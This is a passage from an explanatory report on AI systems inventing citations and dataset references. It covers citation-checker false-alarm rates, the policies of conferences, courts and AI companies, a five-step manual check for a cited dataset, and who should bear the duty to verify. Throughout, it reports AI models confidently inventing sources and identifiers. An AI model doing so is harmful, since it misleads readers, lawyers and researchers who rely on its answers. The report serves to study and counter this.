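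| | GPT-5.5 | 50 of 1,015 (5%) | 1,019 of 1,132 (90%) |

Each team's checker did best on a test the team built itself, so other researchers may get worse results. The tests also count some real papers as fake when the reference has a wrong author or year. Messy references seem to cause many of the false alarms. GPT-5.2 raised none on CiteAudit's set of generated fakes and clean references, but it flagged nearly half of the real references in manuscripts as fake.

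When invented references are rare, even a 5% false-alarm rate makes most flags wrong. At arXiv's estimated rate of 0.39%, CiteAudit would catch about 37 of the 39 invented references in every 10,000 but also flag about 514 real ones, so only 7% of its flags would be right. An author with 40 references would get about two false alarms and could clear them up in a few minutes, but a conference that rejected papers on the flag alone would punish mostly innocent authors. Li and colleagues therefore say that someone should check each flag by hand and that an error doesn't prove misconduct.

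*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) uses a simpler checker with no AI. It accepts only exact matches and typically leaves 5 to 10 references per paper for a person to check.

None of these checkers solves the problem for datasets. CiteTracer sends sources outside the academic literature, such as blog posts and code repositories, straight to manual review, and would probably do the same with a government hydrant file.

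### What publishers, courts and AI companies require

Publishers increasingly reject papers with invented references. Li and colleagues report that the organisers of ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, rejected 647 submissions for fabricated references without full review. ICML and ACM CCS, two other computing conferences, announced similar policies.

Rules that only require authors to disclose AI use seem much weaker. Bienz and colleagues checked papers from four computing conferences that required disclosure. They found no untraceable citations in the 2021 papers, but 38 in 13 of the 353 papers from 2025. None of the papers disclosed using AI to generate citations. The researchers couldn't prove that AI had invented the untraceable citations, so some authors may have had nothing to disclose. But in another paper, the link in a real citation contained ChatGPT's tracking code,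 though the authors had acknowledged using AI only for grammar.

Courts hold the person who files a document responsible for its citations. In the cases described earlier, judges fined the lawyers and not the companies whose tools they had used.

AI companies' rules mostly concern how answers look and how models should behave. OpenAI requires developers to make citations visible and clickable so users can check them, but it doesn't require anyone to check. Its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, said in 2025 that they should indicate uncertainty rather than confidently give information that may be wrong.

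### Checking one dataset by hand

Suppose an AI answer says that the London Fire Brigade publishes a dataset called "London Fire Hydrant Locations" on the London Datastore, updated each quarter. The link returns an error. A reader could check the claim in five steps:

1. **Name.** Search for the exact title, then for its main words. A result on an independent site suggests that the dataset exists, but someone may have copied the name from another AI answer. Bienz and colleagues found one cited title only on ResearchGate, attached to an unfinished paper with empty figures, uploaded on the conference's submission deadline. If nothing turns up, the chatbot may have paraphrased a real title.
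2. **Publisher's catalogue.** Search the Datastore for "hydrant" and look at the brigade's own list of publications. An entry there is the best evidence that the dataset exists. A missing entry shows only that these catalogues don't list it now. A borough or water company might publish it instead, or the brigade might keep it private.
3. **Identifier.** If the answer gives a DOI or catalogue number, check that it leads to the same title. If it leads to something else, the identifier is wrong, but the dataset may still be real, since models often get DOIs wrong even for real papers. Many government datasets have no DOI at all.
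4. **Archived copy.** Enter the broken link in the Wayback Machine and open any copy, since it may only show an error page. A copy of the dataset's page proves that the page once existed, but not that the file is still available. No copy proves little, because the archive appears to miss roughly half of the dead pages that AI search tools cite.
5. **Content.** Open the file and its documentation. Check that it has hydrant locations, covers London and really is updated each quarter. This is the only step that can show whether the dataset supports the answer. It can't show that the locations are accurate, so the reader should also look for who collected them and how.

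If the reader finds nothing in the first four steps, they shouldn't rely on the dataset, though it may still exist. An email to the fire brigade could settle whether it has such a file.

### Whose job is it to check?

Bienz and colleagues hold the people who use and publish references responsible for checking them. They argue that authors should find and read each work themselves, that co-authors should check the whole bibliography, and that conferences should verify citations before accepting a paper. The best reason for this view is that only the person making a claim knows exactly what the source has to show. For example, a provider can confirm that a hydrant dataset exists without knowing whether it is recent enough for a fire-safety report.

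Rao et al. and Kalai et al. look mainly to the people who build and test the systems to prevent and catch invented sources, though neither group says that users can skip checking. The best reason to make providers responsible is that they have the log of fetched pages and can check links automatically for every user. Each user would have to repeat that work by hand, and most people don't even open the links.

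The provider should be responsible for invented addresses because it can detect them far more easily than anyone else. A lawyer or researcher who submits a document should still be responsible for every source in it, because other people will rely on that work. Someone who only wants to find the nearest hydrant has no such duty to others, and a small warning to "check important information" doesn't help if they lack the time or records to check it.
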